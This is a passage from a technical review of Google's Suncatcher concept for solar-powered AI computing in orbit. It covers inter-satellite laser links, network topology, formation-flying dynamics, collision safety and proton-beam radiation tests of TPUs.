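where a is the beam's radius at the telescopes. With a radius of 5 centimeters, L is about 5 kilometers. Halving the radius makes room for four times as many beams but cuts the distance to a quarter.

The first version of the paper used 2πa²/λ, which made every distance twice as long as it should be. That formula would be right if a were the beam's radius at the waist, but a is the radius at the telescopes, where the beam is √2 times wider. The table compares the two versions, with the revised formula extended to an array of 64 beams.

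| Beams in a 10 cm telescope | Capacity each way | Longest distance, first version | Longest distance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 terabits/s | 10 km | 5 km |
| 4 (2 × 2) | 38 terabits/s | 2.5 km | 1.25 km |
| 16 (4 × 4) | 154 terabits/s | 0.63 km | 0.32 km |
| 64 (8 × 8) | 614 terabits/s | 0.15 km | 0.08 km |

In the example cluster, a satellite's closest neighbors are 100 to 200 meters away, and those on the diagonal are at most about 280 meters away. The 16-beam array could reach all of them. At 200 meters, each beam would be 2 centimeters wide, so 25 beams would fit and together carry 240 terabits per second.

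The correction halves the number of beams that fit at any given distance. It also rules out the 64-beam array, which would now work only when satellites are within 80 meters of each other, closer than they are meant to fly. The 10-terabit target can still be met because a single beam with slightly tighter channel spacing is enough.

Even the corrected distances are best cases, because they leave out imperfect optics, pointing errors and the clipping of the beam at the telescope's rim. A laser beam has no sharp edge, and about 13% of its power falls outside the radius a, where it can reach the receiver for the next beam. Google's receivers would mix the incoming light with light from a reference laser, a method called coherent detection, which helps reject this stray light. Google also gained experience with parallel beams by working on Palomar, an optical switch it uses in its data centers.

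Electric power may limit the links more than optics does. A 400-gigabit transceiver of this kind typically draws 15 to 20 watts, so the 24 transceivers for one beam would use about 400 watts at each end. Linking to a single neighbor with an array of 16 beams would take 384 transceivers and 6 to 8 kilowatts, more than a fifth of the example satellite's 28 kilowatts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues don't give a power budget for the links.

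### The bench test

Google's team built its bench demonstrator from off-the-shelf parts. The demonstrator sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction, which is eight times the rate of the fastest commercial satellite lasers but a twelfth of what one Suncatcher beam should carry.

The test supports the idea that equipment designed for fiber also works when the light crosses open space. Adding more wavelengths is probably the easier remaining step, since telecommunications companies routinely send dozens through one fiber. It is less certain that parallel beams will work, because the demonstrator used a single pair of transceivers.

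Both ends of the link also stood still. In orbit, two vibrating satellites would have to locate each other, keep their telescopes aligned as they move, and perhaps switch their links to other satellites without interrupting the computation. Google plans to test a laser link between two satellites in 2027.

### Holding the beam on target

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues allow a beam to wander by up to a tenth of the telescope's radius. For a 10-centimeter telescope at 5 kilometers, that is 5 millimeters, or an angle of 1 microradian (1 millimeter per kilometer of distance). They consider this readily achievable because commercial terminals routinely hold their aim over thousands of kilometers. The same rule allows a larger error inside the cluster, about 4 microradians for the 16-beam array at 300 meters.

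In the paper's formation, neighboring satellites drift past each other at about 10 centimeters per second. From a satellite that keeps its panels toward the Sun, a neighbor appears to swing about 20 degrees to either side and back, twice per orbit. Its direction changes by up to about 1,000 microradians per second, and the telescope has to follow it to within a few microradians.

The same eight satellites surround a given satellite throughout the orbit, but the closest one keeps changing. A link could stay with one partner while the distance between them doubles and halves. If links switched to whichever satellite was closest, the terminals would have to find a new partner each time. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that pointing and this search limit the performance of current satellite links more than laser power does. Each contact loses some of its time to the search,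 and keeping the same partners would avoid most of that loss.

Vibration is harder to predict. Satellites turn by speeding up or slowing down internal flywheels, called reaction wheels, which also shake the structure slightly. *Annular beams for reliable intersatellite optical communications* (2026) lists these wheels and tiny meteoroid impacts among the causes of jitter. Tracking systems remove most of it, but the remainder makes the received power fluctuate. The paper proposes spreading the light over a broader area, which lowers the peak power but steadies the signal. Suncatcher has plenty of light to spare for this with a single beam, but in an array, broader beams would spill into one another.

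A link is also only about as steady as its less steady terminal. *Analytical Channel Modeling and Stability Aware Optimization of Optical Inter Satellite Links* (Safi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability of an outage when both terminals jitter independently and checks the result by simulation. Steadying only the better terminal brought little improvement. One satellite with a worn reaction wheel could therefore degrade all its links in a cluster, however steady its neighbors are.

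Stray sunlight can also lower a link's bandwidth if the receiver points too close to the Sun, as *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) notes. Google's flat cluster largely avoids this problem because all its links lie in the orbital plane. The Sun is never more than 31 degrees from the orbit's axis, so it stays at least 59 degrees from the direction any receiver points.

Some designers look for alternatives to lasers. Over a few hundred meters, electronically steered radio antennas could replace them, with wider beams that are easier to aim. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) cites a ground test that sent 221 gigabits per second over 500 meters at frequencies around 300 gigahertz. That rate is useful but less than a fortieth of Google's target. Gaalema and colleagues place all the chips on one large satellite, where they match the 800 gigabits per second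 of Google's bench test with half a meter of copper cable.

### Connecting the whole cluster

The network's speed depends not only on the speed of each link but also on which satellites are linked, which the paper doesn't specify. The simplest choice is a mesh, in which each satellite links only to the ones beside it and relays traffic for the others. If each of the 81 satellites had four such links, a message between opposite sides of the cluster could need up to 14 hops. Only about nine links would join the two halves of the cluster, and all traffic between the halves would have to share them.

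In a flat mesh, the number of links across the middle of the cluster rises only with the square root of the number of satellites. Pénot and Balakrishnan conclude in *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (2026) that a simple mesh becomes unsuitable beyond a few dozen satellites, because paths get too long and links near the center become congested.

Jobs that run on different chips can still slow each other down when their data crosses the same relay links. Luo and Zhang (2026), in *OrbitWeaver*, simulated this on clusters of 16 to 64 graphics processors, using recorded workloads. Their planner, an AI agent based on a language model, decides which part of each job runs on which processor and which job's data goes first, then revises the plan based on simulated results. It cut the average time to finish a job by 6 to 34% compared with three existing methods.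 The gain comes from software alone, but the planner must be given the jobs in advance, and the simulation assumes the links never change.

Large data centers on Earth avoid the bottleneck with a Clos network. Racks of computers connect to layers of switches, which provide many parallel paths between any two racks. Pénot and Balakrishnan, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adapted this to orbit by using some satellites as switches. In their three-layer version, each computing satellite needs to link to only two switching satellites, but each switching satellite has many more links.

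To test whether such a network could fit a real formation, the researchers simulated a full orbit and listed every pair of satellites that never lose sight of each other. An optimization program then looked for a way to give each satellite a role so that all the required links used only those pairs. It found one in every three- or four-layer case they tried, with clusters 0.5 to 2 kilometers in radius and up to 12 links per switching satellite.

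The cost is computing power, because a satellite full of laser terminals has little room for chips. In a complete network with L layers and k links per switching satellite, the share of satellites left for computing is

r = k/(k + 4L − 6)

With 12 links per switch, three layers can connect at most 54 satellites. A cluster of 81 would need a fourth layer, and only about 55% of the satellites in a full four-layer network do any computing. With 16 links per switch, three layers would be enough and the share would rise to 73%, but each switching satellite would have to aim 16 lasers at once.

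Pénot and Balakrishnan tested the network on their own formations, not Google's. One formation rotates like a solid disk, so the distances between satellites never change and no satellite drifts into another pair's beam. The disk is tilted 60 degrees from the orbital plane, though, and some of its links point within 30 degrees of the orbit's axis. The simulation keeps the Sun 8 degrees from that axis, but near one solstice the actual angle is 31 degrees, so some receivers would point almost directly at the Sun once per orbit.

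### Training at the scale of a large data center

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) is the most skeptical analysis of the network, but it considers much larger clusters. It compares a one-gigawatt data center on the ground, with 8,000 racks, to 8,000 satellites of similar computing power. The satellites form either a flat grid or a cube, with extra links joining opposite edges, and use lasers of 100 gigabits per second.

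The comparison depends on bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can pass between two halves of the network. At every training step, each rack or satellite works on its own batch of text, and then all of them average their proposed changes to the model, which sends data between the halves. For a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) and batches of a million tokens, van Berkel estimates that the machines perform 500,000 calculations for each byte sent between the halves. At the ground data center's speed of 2 × 10²¹ calculations per second, the network has to move 4,000 terabytes per second between them.

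| Network of 8,000 racks or satellites | With 100-gigabit lasers | With 10-terabit lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grid in orbit | 2.25 terabytes/s | 225 terabytes/s |
| Cube in orbit | 10 terabytes/s | 1,000 terabytes/s |
| Clos network on the ground | 28,800 terabytes/s | not applicable |

With today's lasers, training in orbit would run hundreds to nearly two thousand times slower. At Google's target speed, it would run 4 times slower in the cube and 18 times slower in the flat grid. The slowdown also depends on batch size, because larger batches need less frequent averaging. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with batches of up to 16 million tokens. At that size, training would need only 250 terabytes per second by the same calculation, which the cube could supply and the flat grid would nearly reach.

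Van Berkel's main result therefore overstates the bandwidth objection to Google's design, and delay is a stronger objection. A message may need dozens of hops, and van Berkel estimates a total delay of 600 microseconds for the cube and 1,800 for the flat grid, compared with 4 on the ground. The orbital figures assume 20 microseconds per hop. Light takes less than one microsecond to cross 200 meters, so most of the assumed delay would have to come from equipment on the satellites, and faster switches could reduce it.

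Common averaging methods also send data across the middle of such grids several times. The satellites would have to steer 32,000 to 48,000 beams, and the links between opposite edges would have to span the whole formation. Larger satellites wouldn't necessarily help, because a cluster of fewer satellites has fewer links across its middle. Van Berkel thinks it optimistic to expect thousands of satellites, acting as one machine, to train the largest models competitively even within ten years. An 81-satellite cluster could train or adapt smaller models with far fewer hops.

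### Splitting inference between satellites

Inference puts less strain on the network, and van Berkel expects single satellites to handle it. When a model is too large or gets too many requests for one satellite, the best way to divide the work depends on how often the parts exchange data. Troch and colleagues calculated this for satellites with one rack of processors each and links of up to 800 gigabits per second.

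One satellite can process the user's whole prompt and send the intermediate results, called the key-value cache, to another satellite, which generates the answer. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, the cache of the open model Qwen3-235B takes up 12.6 gigabytes. The cache crosses the link only once, so capacity matters far more than distance. At 100 gigabits per second, the transfer accounts for 24 to 31% of the wait for the first token, depending on the prompt's length. At 800 gigabits per second, it accounts for 4 to 6%, similar to a system on the ground. Increasing the distance between the satellites from 300 meters to 1,000 kilometers adds only about 3 milliseconds.

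A model can also be divided more finely, by splitting every layer between satellites. Many recent models contain large pools of small specialized networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If the experts are on one satellite and the rest of the model is on another, each token requires a round trip between the satellites at every layer. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so at a distance of 100 kilometers, the travel time of light alone adds up to 63 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 16 tokens per second.

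To deliver 100 tokens per second and spend at most a tenth of the time on communication, the satellites have to be within 1 to 3 kilometers of each other. For 1,000 tokens per second, the limit is a few hundred meters, and faster links can't extend it. Satellites in an ordinary constellation are much too far apart. In *Space AI Infrastructure*, neighbors are 4,900 kilometers apart, and a signal takes at least 16.4 milliseconds to travel between them, compared with 6.7 microseconds across a 2-kilometer cluster.

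At Suncatcher's spacing, links of 100 to 400 gigabits per second, well below the rate in Google's bench test, would be enough for the 100-token target. The calculation assumes that tokens are processed one at a time, with no competition for the link. A busy service would process many users' tokens together and would need more capacity as the number of tokens grew.

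## Flying 81 satellites in close formation

No operator has flown dozens of satellites as close together as Google's design requires. Google chose separate satellites because one large structure would take years to assemble in orbit.

### One large structure or many small satellites

Starcloud's white paper *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024) describes a station with 5 gigawatts of power and a solar array about 4 kilometers on each side. The computers would travel in containers of up to 100 tonnes, each of which could fill a rocket. In orbit, every container would dock with a central spine through a single port that carries power, coolant and thousands of optical fibers. Panels and radiators would spread outward from the spine to form a flat sheet.

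A station like this needs no lasers between its computers and no formation flying. The 2026 paper *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* likewise predicts that putting servers on a space station would reduce the work of coordinating orbits and passing data between satellites.

The main drawback is assembly. Feilden and colleagues expect to need fewer than 100 launches for the computers and about as many for the panels and radiators. At their figure of 40 megawatts per launch, the computers alone would take 125 launches, so getting below 100 depends on denser racks. The blogger andercot's *Do Orbital Data Centers Make Sense?* compares the task with building the International Space Station, which is 109 meters across and took a decade to assemble.

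Pénot and Balakrishnan point out that large temperature differences would also develop across such a structure. Its size makes debris harder to dodge, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). A station 4 kilometers wide would have to move 2 kilometers to avoid an object heading for its center, while a satellite 35 meters across would have to move about 20 meters, plus a margin for uncertainty in the object's path.

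Google's approach has its own overhead, because every satellite needs thrusters, steering, batteries and lasers. Matching Starcloud's 5 gigawatts would take about 180,000 satellites of 28 kilowatts each, in more than 2,000 clusters. They would weigh about 100,000 tonnes, compared with roughly 20,000 tonnes for Starcloud's design, which would take 200 launches. But Starcloud's figure is 4 kilograms per kilowatt, less than half that of even the integrated panels Gaalema and colleagues propose. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from Starcloud's optimistic component weights rather than from its shared structure.

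In return, a fault in one satellite is less likely to spread. *Space AI Infrastructure* notes that when debris disables part of a cluster, the other satellites can take over the work, and the operator replaces only the damaged ones. Operators can also launch and dispose of each satellite separately.

Some designs fall in between. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* suggests satellites of 50 to 250 kilowatts that dock with a shared spine for repairs and fast networking but can leave and survive alone if the spine fails. The cable in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* needs no stiff frame, because gravity pulls harder on its lower end and keeps it taut. Tethers up to 31.7 kilometers long have flown.

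### The equations of relative motion

To find a workable formation, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with the Hill-Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. The astronomer George William Hill developed the underlying method in the 1870s to study the Moon, and W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire applied it to spacecraft rendezvous in 1960. The equations describe how a satellite moves as seen from a nearby point on a circular orbit, in this case the center of the cluster:

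ẍ − 2nẏ − 3n²x = 0

ÿ + 2nẋ = 0

z̈ + n²z = 0

Here x is the satellite's height above the formation's center, y its distance ahead, and z its distance to the side, out of the orbital plane. One dot means speed and two mean acceleration. The center circles the Earth at angular speed n, about 0.00107 radians per second at an altitude of 650 kilometers.

The 2n terms appear because the coordinates rotate with the orbit. The 3n²x term appears because, above the center, gravity is weaker and the outward push of the circular motion is stronger, so a satellite there tends to move farther up. The third equation is independent of the other two and describes a simple side-to-side swing, once per orbit.

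The second equation means that ẏ + 2nx never changes. If c stands for this constant, then ẏ = c − 2nx, and the first equation becomes

ẍ + n²x = 2nc

Its solution, with the matching one for y, is

x = 2c/n + A cos(nt + φ)

y = y₀ − 3ct − 2A sin(nt + φ)

The satellite rises and falls by A while it moves forward and back by 2A, a quarter of a cycle out of step, so it traces a closed ellipse twice as long as it is high. This happens because the satellite's orbit is very slightly oval. It travels faster than the center near its low point and gets ahead, and it falls behind near its high point.

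The term −3ct is a steady drift, and it disappears only if c = 0, which means

ẏ = −2nx

For example, a satellite 100 meters above the center must move backward at 21 centimeters per second relative to it. Satellites that meet this condition have orbits the same size as the center's, so they take the same time to circle the Earth.

### The example cluster

The 81 satellites in Google's example form a square grid, which the team chose mainly because it is easy to describe.

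The satellites' motion can be pictured as 81 points on a disk 1 kilometer across, spaced 100 meters apart in rows and columns. The disk turns once per orbit. At any moment, stretching it to twice its length along the direction of flight gives every satellite's position, so the cluster always fits inside an ellipse 2 kilometers long and 1 kilometer high.

Two neighbors are 100 meters apart when one is directly above the other. A quarter of an orbit later, one is directly ahead of the other and they are 200 meters apart. Every pair moves together and apart twice per orbit, so the cluster's shape also goes through two cycles. A satellite at the rim passes 500 meters above the center, then 1 kilometer behind it, 500 meters below it and 1 kilometer ahead of it.

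If the Earth were a perfect sphere and gravity were the only force, this pattern would repeat forever without any propellant.

### How quickly errors grow

Suppose that one satellite's orbit is a meter too large, measured from the Earth's center. In the solution above, 2c/n is then 1 meter, and the satellite falls behind at a speed of 3c. Over one orbit, which lasts 2π/n, the drift is

3c × 2π/n = 3π × 1 m ≈ 9.4 m

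An error of half a millimeter per second in a satellite's forward speed is enough to make it drift about 140 meters over a day's 14.7 orbits, which is more than the smallest gap between neighboring satellites.

The satellites therefore need regular corrections, but only for forces that affect them differently. The Moon's pull, by contrast, is almost identical across 2 kilometers, so it moves the cluster as a whole.

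The Earth's equatorial bulge has the largest uneven effect. It slowly distorts the ellipses, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that changing their proportions from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 cancels most of the distortion. For an ellipse 2 kilometers long, this changes the height by less than 4 meters. They estimate that correcting the remaining drift requires less than 3 meters per second of delta-v, the total change in speed that the thrusters must supply, per year for each kilometer from the center. They call this estimate simplistic. For a satellite at the rim, it adds up to less than 15 meters per second over five years.

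Air drag is harder to predict. A trace of atmosphere remains at 650 kilometers, and its density varies about 23-fold with the Sun's activity. McKeen and Manchester (2026) studied Google's concept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Decentralized Formation Control with Differential Drag for Close-Proximity Satellite Clusters*. They calculate that in average conditions, a satellite with its panels broadside to the air would slow by 0.85 micrometers per second every second. If the drag on two neighbors differed by 1% of that, their spacing would change by about 95 meters in a day and 380 meters in two, because the drift keeps speeding up.

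Sunlight also pushes on the panels, about as hard as drag does when they fly broadside. In a dawn-dusk orbit, most of that push is sideways. Like drag, it depends on how each satellite's panels are tilted.

Drag also lowers the whole cluster, and raising it again takes more propellant than correcting its shape. McKeen and Manchester estimate that raising it takes 1 meter per second of delta-v a year when the Sun is quiet, about 5 in average conditions, and 20 when the Sun is active. Their total three-year budget for the flat layout, including a reserve for avoiding collisions, is 21.5 meters per second in average conditions. A 575-kilogram satellite would need about half a kilogram of propellant for this, using a type of electric thruster that has already flown. The result supports Google's expectation that the formation needs only a modest amount of delta-v.

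### Steering the cluster

Google proposes a controller trained in simulation. The software predicts how all the satellites would move under a trial plan of thruster firings and adds up a penalty for every moment the cluster is out of shape. It then works backward through the simulated orbit, using differentiation as in neural network training, to calculate how each adjustable number in the controller affected the penalty. It changes the numbers to reduce the penalty and repeats the process until the plan is good enough.

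One backward pass shows how to improve thousands of numbers at once, but the controller can only be as good as the simulation. Any force missing from the simulation appears as unexpected drift, which takes extra propellant to correct. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe this method in a supplement to the paper and report no test of it. They also don't specify how much of the controller would be learned, calling it "ML-based" (based on machine learning) in the first version and "ML-enhanced" in the revision.

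McKeen and Manchester designed a different controller that doesn't use machine learning, and tested it in simulation. Their satellites steer mostly by tilting their panels up to 20 degrees away from the Sun, which changes the drag and the push of sunlight and reduces their power by at most 6%. Every three minutes, each satellite calculates where several possible tilts would take it and picks the best one. The satellites use thrusters only to make sideways corrections and occasionally to raise the whole cluster, so the exhaust is less likely to hit a neighbor.

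Each satellite keeps its place relative to the cluster's average position, not to a lead satellite. The satellites estimate that average by exchanging data with their neighbors. In a separate test, their estimates converged to within a meter of each other in less than four minutes.

The controller kept 81 simulated satellites to within about 3 meters of their assigned places, on average, in nine combinations of solar activity and Sun angle. In a longer run of 600 orbits, or 41 days, the error did not grow. The satellites flew in a tilted version of Google's layout, and the test assumed that they had position data accurate to within about a meter.

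Getting into formation was harder than staying in it. The basic controller could bring satellites into place from 26 meters away, but not from 35. One thruster correction at the start extended this to 173 meters, but several satellites came dangerously close to others on the way, so a real deployment would need planned paths. The shared average is also a weakness. A satellite that reports a false position shifts the reference for all the others, and the design has no way to reject the bad data.

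Pairs of satellites have already flown this close. The German radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X began flying a few hundred meters apart in 2010, and in 2025 the European Space Agency's two Proba-3 satellites stayed 150 meters apart, to within a millimeter, for hours. Operators have also used differences in drag to control satellites, mostly to space them out along an orbit. But operators of an 81-satellite cluster would have to monitor 3,240 distances between satellites instead of one. The earlier work that McKeen and Manchester review involves distances of kilometers or at most tens of satellites. Google has flown only one satellite so far.

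### Collisions inside the cluster

Neighboring satellites in the flat layout drift past each other slowly, and even those on opposite sides move at no more than 2 meters per second relative to each other. A collision at these speeds would be less violent than a debris impact at several kilometers per second, but it could still break a 17-meter solar wing or push both satellites toward others.

Engineers call a formation passively safe if its satellites stay clear of each other for some time after control fails. Google's flat layout does poorly by this standard. Twice per orbit, any two neighbors are at the same height, with one only 200 meters directly ahead of the other. An error in the size of a satellite's orbit makes it drift along this line, so a failed satellite soon moves into its neighbors' way.

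The remedy is to add the sideways swing from the third equation and time it so that two neighboring satellites are farthest apart sideways when they are at the same height. Seen from behind, they then circle each other at a constant distance of 100 meters, so one can drift past the other without colliding. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention this swing as an option but leave it out of their example.

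McKeen and Manchester simulated several layouts, with 2,000 trials for each type of failure. A trial failed when the centers of two satellites came within 35 meters of each other, about the width of one satellite with its panels extended. In the table, a satellite that has lost control no longer corrects its position but still points its panels at the Sun.

| Layout | Satellites | Clear after 5 days, one satellite without control | Clear after 5 days, all without control | Average delta-v over 3 years |
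|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, as in Google's example | 81 | 0% | 0% | 21.5 m/s |
| Full sideways swing | 81 | 85% | over 99% | 78 m/s |
| Swing reduced by 30% in one direction | 81 | 86% | 99% | 71 m/s |
| Single line | 21 | 97% | 100% | 117 m/s |

In the flat layout, satellites came too close to each other within hours. With the full swing, in 99% of trials the satellites stayed clear of each other for 1.6 days after one lost control, and for 6.5 days after all of them did, because they then drifted as a group.

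Most of the extra delta-v goes into counteracting the Earth's bulge, which shifts the timing between the vertical and sideways motions by about 3 degrees a day. Without correction, the protection would be gone in four weeks. Over three years, the full swing uses about 1.3 kilograms more propellant per satellite than the flat layout, a small amount for more than a day of warning.

It would also change little else in Google's design. The satellites would still lie in a single plane, tilted about 27 degrees from the orbit. Neighbors would be 100 to 224 meters apart, within range of the lasers. They would stay at least 80 meters apart as seen from the Sun, too far to shade one another.

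Sudden pushes are more dangerous. If a thruster fault changes one satellite's velocity by 5 centimeters per second, the satellite breaks the 35-meter limit within 23 minutes in 1% of trials with the full swing. A neighbor could dodge by firing its thruster sideways for two minutes, but it would need another quarter of an orbit, about 24 minutes, to move 35 meters. Dodging with drag would take nearly four hours. In the worst cases, even an immediate response would come too late. McKeen and Manchester leave emergency avoidance to later work.

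### Fitting in more satellites

Pénot and Balakrishnan looked for layouts that hold more satellites in the same space. With the same 100-meter minimum distance and 1-kilometer radius, they fit 367 satellites instead of 81. Google's layout holds fewer because its flat ellipse covers only half of the available disk, and its satellites need 200 meters along the flight path to be 100 meters apart vertically. Its square grid also packs less tightly than a hexagonal one.

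Their solution is the tilted, rigidly rotating disk on which they tested their network. The tilt turns every ellipse into a circle, so the satellites can fill the whole disk. The planned space observatory LISA will use the same kind of motion around the Sun.

The tighter packing makes the cluster less safe. Two satellites in this disk can reach the same height and sideways position at the same moment, so they line up along the flight path, as in Google's layout, with only 100 meters between neighbors. The simulation also leaves out the effect of the Earth's bulge on the formation. Near the solstice when some of the disk's laser receivers would face the Sun, sunlight would strike the disk edge-on during part of each orbit, so satellites would shade one another.

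Pénot and Balakrishnan also stacked tilted layers into a three-dimensional cluster. At Google's dimensions it holds 264 satellites, fewer than the disk, but it holds more than the disk when the radius is at least 13.5 times the minimum distance between satellites. However, the satellites shade one another if they are more than about 6 meters across, and a satellite like Google's example is about 35 meters across.

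## What radiation does to the chips

Google designed its TPUs for use on the ground, where the atmosphere absorbs nearly all radiation from space. Spacecraft traditionally carry radiation-hardened chips, which have circuits adapted to tolerate stray particles. Van Berkel rules these out for AI in orbit because they cost more, run slower and lag several generations behind ordinary chips. Starlink satellites use hardened versions of a microcontroller and a programmable chip, but both are far slower than a TPU. Suncatcher would instead fly ordinary TPUs behind a metal shield and handle the remaining errors with techniques such as error-correcting memory.

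### Gradual damage and sudden faults

Total ionizing dose is the radiation energy that a chip absorbs over its life. Passing particles knock electrons loose in the transistors' insulating layers, and some of the resulting positive charge stays there. As this charge builds up, transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage, until the chip fails. Engineers measure the dose in rads, each equal to a hundredth of a joule per kilogram of silicon.

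A single event effect occurs the moment one energetic particle strikes a chip. The particle leaves a dense track of free electrons in the silicon, and the resulting pulse of current can flip a stored bit or disturb a calculation in progress. The chip usually survives, but its output is wrong. A hit on a control circuit can crash the whole chip, and in the worst case the particle causes a short circuit, called latchup, that can burn out the chip.

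Some features that make AI chips fast also make them easier to disturb. According to *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents a fault-tolerant AI accelerator for satellites, high clock speeds and low voltages increase the risk from stray pulses, and smaller transistors make it more likely that one particle flips several bits. A fault in a shared part, such as the scheduler, can spread to many of the arithmetic units. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that newer chips used to be less sensitive than older ones, but that this trend doesn't hold beyond the 5-nanometer generation. A good result for Trillium therefore may not carry over to its successors.

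### The dose behind a centimeter of aluminum

At 650 kilometers, much of the radiation that reaches a shielded chip is fast protons trapped in Earth's magnetic field. The belt of trapped protons dips lowest over the South Atlantic, and a satellite in Google's orbit crosses this region several times a day. Near the poles, where the magnetic field gives less protection, cosmic rays from outside the solar system and particles from solar eruptions also reach the satellite.

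Google's researchers estimate that a chip behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. That much aluminum stops protons of up to about 50 MeV (mega-electronvolts, a unit of particle energy) and nearly all electrons. Stopping 100 MeV protons would take about 37 millimeters of aluminum, which would weigh nearly four times as much. Shielding can also produce secondary radiation, as *AI Infrastructure in Space* notes.

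The paper gives no mass for the shield, but an aluminum sheet 10 millimeters thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. A closed box of this sheet 1 meter long, 50 centimeters wide and 20 centimeters high, which might hold a few dozen TPUs, would weigh about 43 kilograms, or 7.5% of the 575-kilogram example satellite. The extra mass could be smaller, because heat sinks, batteries and the satellite's frame also block radiation. Shielding would add a similar share of mass if the chips were spread across the solar array, as Gaalema and colleagues propose. Covering both faces of each chip module would add at least 0.8 kilograms to a 9-kilogram panel.

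### A Trillium system in a proton beam

To measure how such protons affect a TPU, Köster and Pravahan tested a Trillium system and its host server, which manages the TPUs, at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory at the University of California, Davis. The laboratory's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, produced a beam of 67 MeV protons 8 centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory evenly. The team describes the results as the first published for a chip of this kind.

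The chips ran at full power, so their heat sinks had to stay on. Because the main heat sink would have blocked the beam, the researchers irradiated the chips from below. The protons had to pass through a millimeter of aluminum, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board to reach the silicon. A 67 MeV proton can cross 18 millimeters of aluminum or 6.5 millimeters of copper, so most of the protons got through. Radiation-sensitive film confirmed this. The protons slowed along the way and reached the silicon with a spread of energies.

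The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad per minute. Even at the lowest rate, the chips accumulated radiation 7,000 times as fast as they would in orbit, and at the highest rate they received a five-year orbital dose in 45 seconds.

The researchers ran three kinds of software during the exposure. Memory tests wrote patterns to the high-bandwidth memory and read them back, logging errors without stopping. Compute tests kept the arithmetic units busy but barely used that memory. The third kind ran a complete transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. The compute and transformer tests stopped at the first significant error, so the researchers could tell how much radiation the chip had received by then.

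Accumulated dose was a minor problem. The memory was the first part to behave irregularly, after 2,000 rad (2 krad), or 2.7 times the five-year dose. All other tests kept running correctly up to the maximum of 15 krad, which one chip received and which equals a century's exposure in orbit. The team found no permanent failure attributable to dose. Google's announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Next Moonshot Is Putting TPUs In Space With 'Project Suncatcher'*, called the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard for space applications", a description that fits the dose results better than the error rates.

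### How often errors occur

The table converts the error rates in the revised paper to time in orbit, at a dose of 150 rad a year. The last column assumes 10,000 TPUs, with one host server for every eight.

| Fault | Average dose per event | Events per year | With 10,000 TPUs, one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad | 7.5 to 10.4 per TPU | 5 to 7 minutes |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 per TPU | 15 minutes |
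| Chip-level crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 per TPU | 29 hours |
| Host crash, from its processor | 450 rad | 0.33 per host | 21 hours |
| Host crash, from its memory | 400 rad | 0.38 per host | 19 hours |

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that no error check reports. In this processor, it comes mainly from the logic circuits and on-chip memory, and occurs about once per 17 rad on average. The researchers convert this to one error for every 130 million protons that cross each square centimeter of the chip.

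The high-bandwidth memory stores extra bits alongside its data as an error-correcting code, which lets it repair a single flipped bit. When several bits in the same group flip, the memory can often only report that the data is damaged, which is an uncorrectable error. The number of errors it repaired during the test is unknown because its firmware reports them only above a threshold.

The first version of the paper still treated high-bandwidth memory as the weakest part and reported that logic and on-chip memory failed only once per 150 rad. It also reported one silent error per 107 rad in one test run, and the researchers asked for more data to confirm that rate. The revision gives a silent error rate about six times as high and traces these errors to the processor, but leaves the rate of uncorrectable memory errors unchanged. The team doesn't explain the reason for the correction.

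The estimate for inference changed from one failure in 10 million inferences to one in 3 million. The revision assumes that a chip completes one inference per second, and the older figure fits the same assumption. At that rate, a chip completes 31.5 million inferences a year, so nine silent errors a year come to one in 3.5 million. Longer jobs are more likely to fail, and an answer that occupied eight chips for ten seconds would fail about once in 45,000 times.

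Google's researchers think the rate of errors from radiation is probably acceptable for inference. Language models make mistakes much more often than that even without radiation, and a wrong calculation usually affects only the answers in progress.

An error can also persist across many inputs. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, irradiated a small AI accelerator while it classified images. In one incident, the accelerator assigned 39 consecutive inputs to a category that none of the test images belonged to, without slowing down. It ran on a programmable chip, where a particle can alter the stored settings that define the circuits. A TPU's circuits are fixed, but a corrupted value in its on-chip memory could still affect every calculation that uses it until software overwrites it.

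### Why silent errors are worse in training

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not determine how these errors would affect training. A reported error delays training because the job stops and resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. After a silent error, the job continues with a wrong number. The chips average their gradients (proposed changes to the model) at every step, so one chip's error can enter every copy of the model and the next checkpoint.

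*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that some faults resemble harmless noise. Others make the loss (the measure of a model's prediction errors) jump, or cause a lasting change in the course of training.

Much depends on which bit flips. AI chips usually calculate in bfloat16, a number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. A flipped digit bit changes a number by at most half. Flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by

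2^(2^j)

where j runs from 0 to 7. The factor is 2 for the lowest exponent bit and about 3 × 10³⁸ for the highest. Small numbers have more zeros among these bits, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. Gradients are typically small, and one that grows this much can swamp the average.

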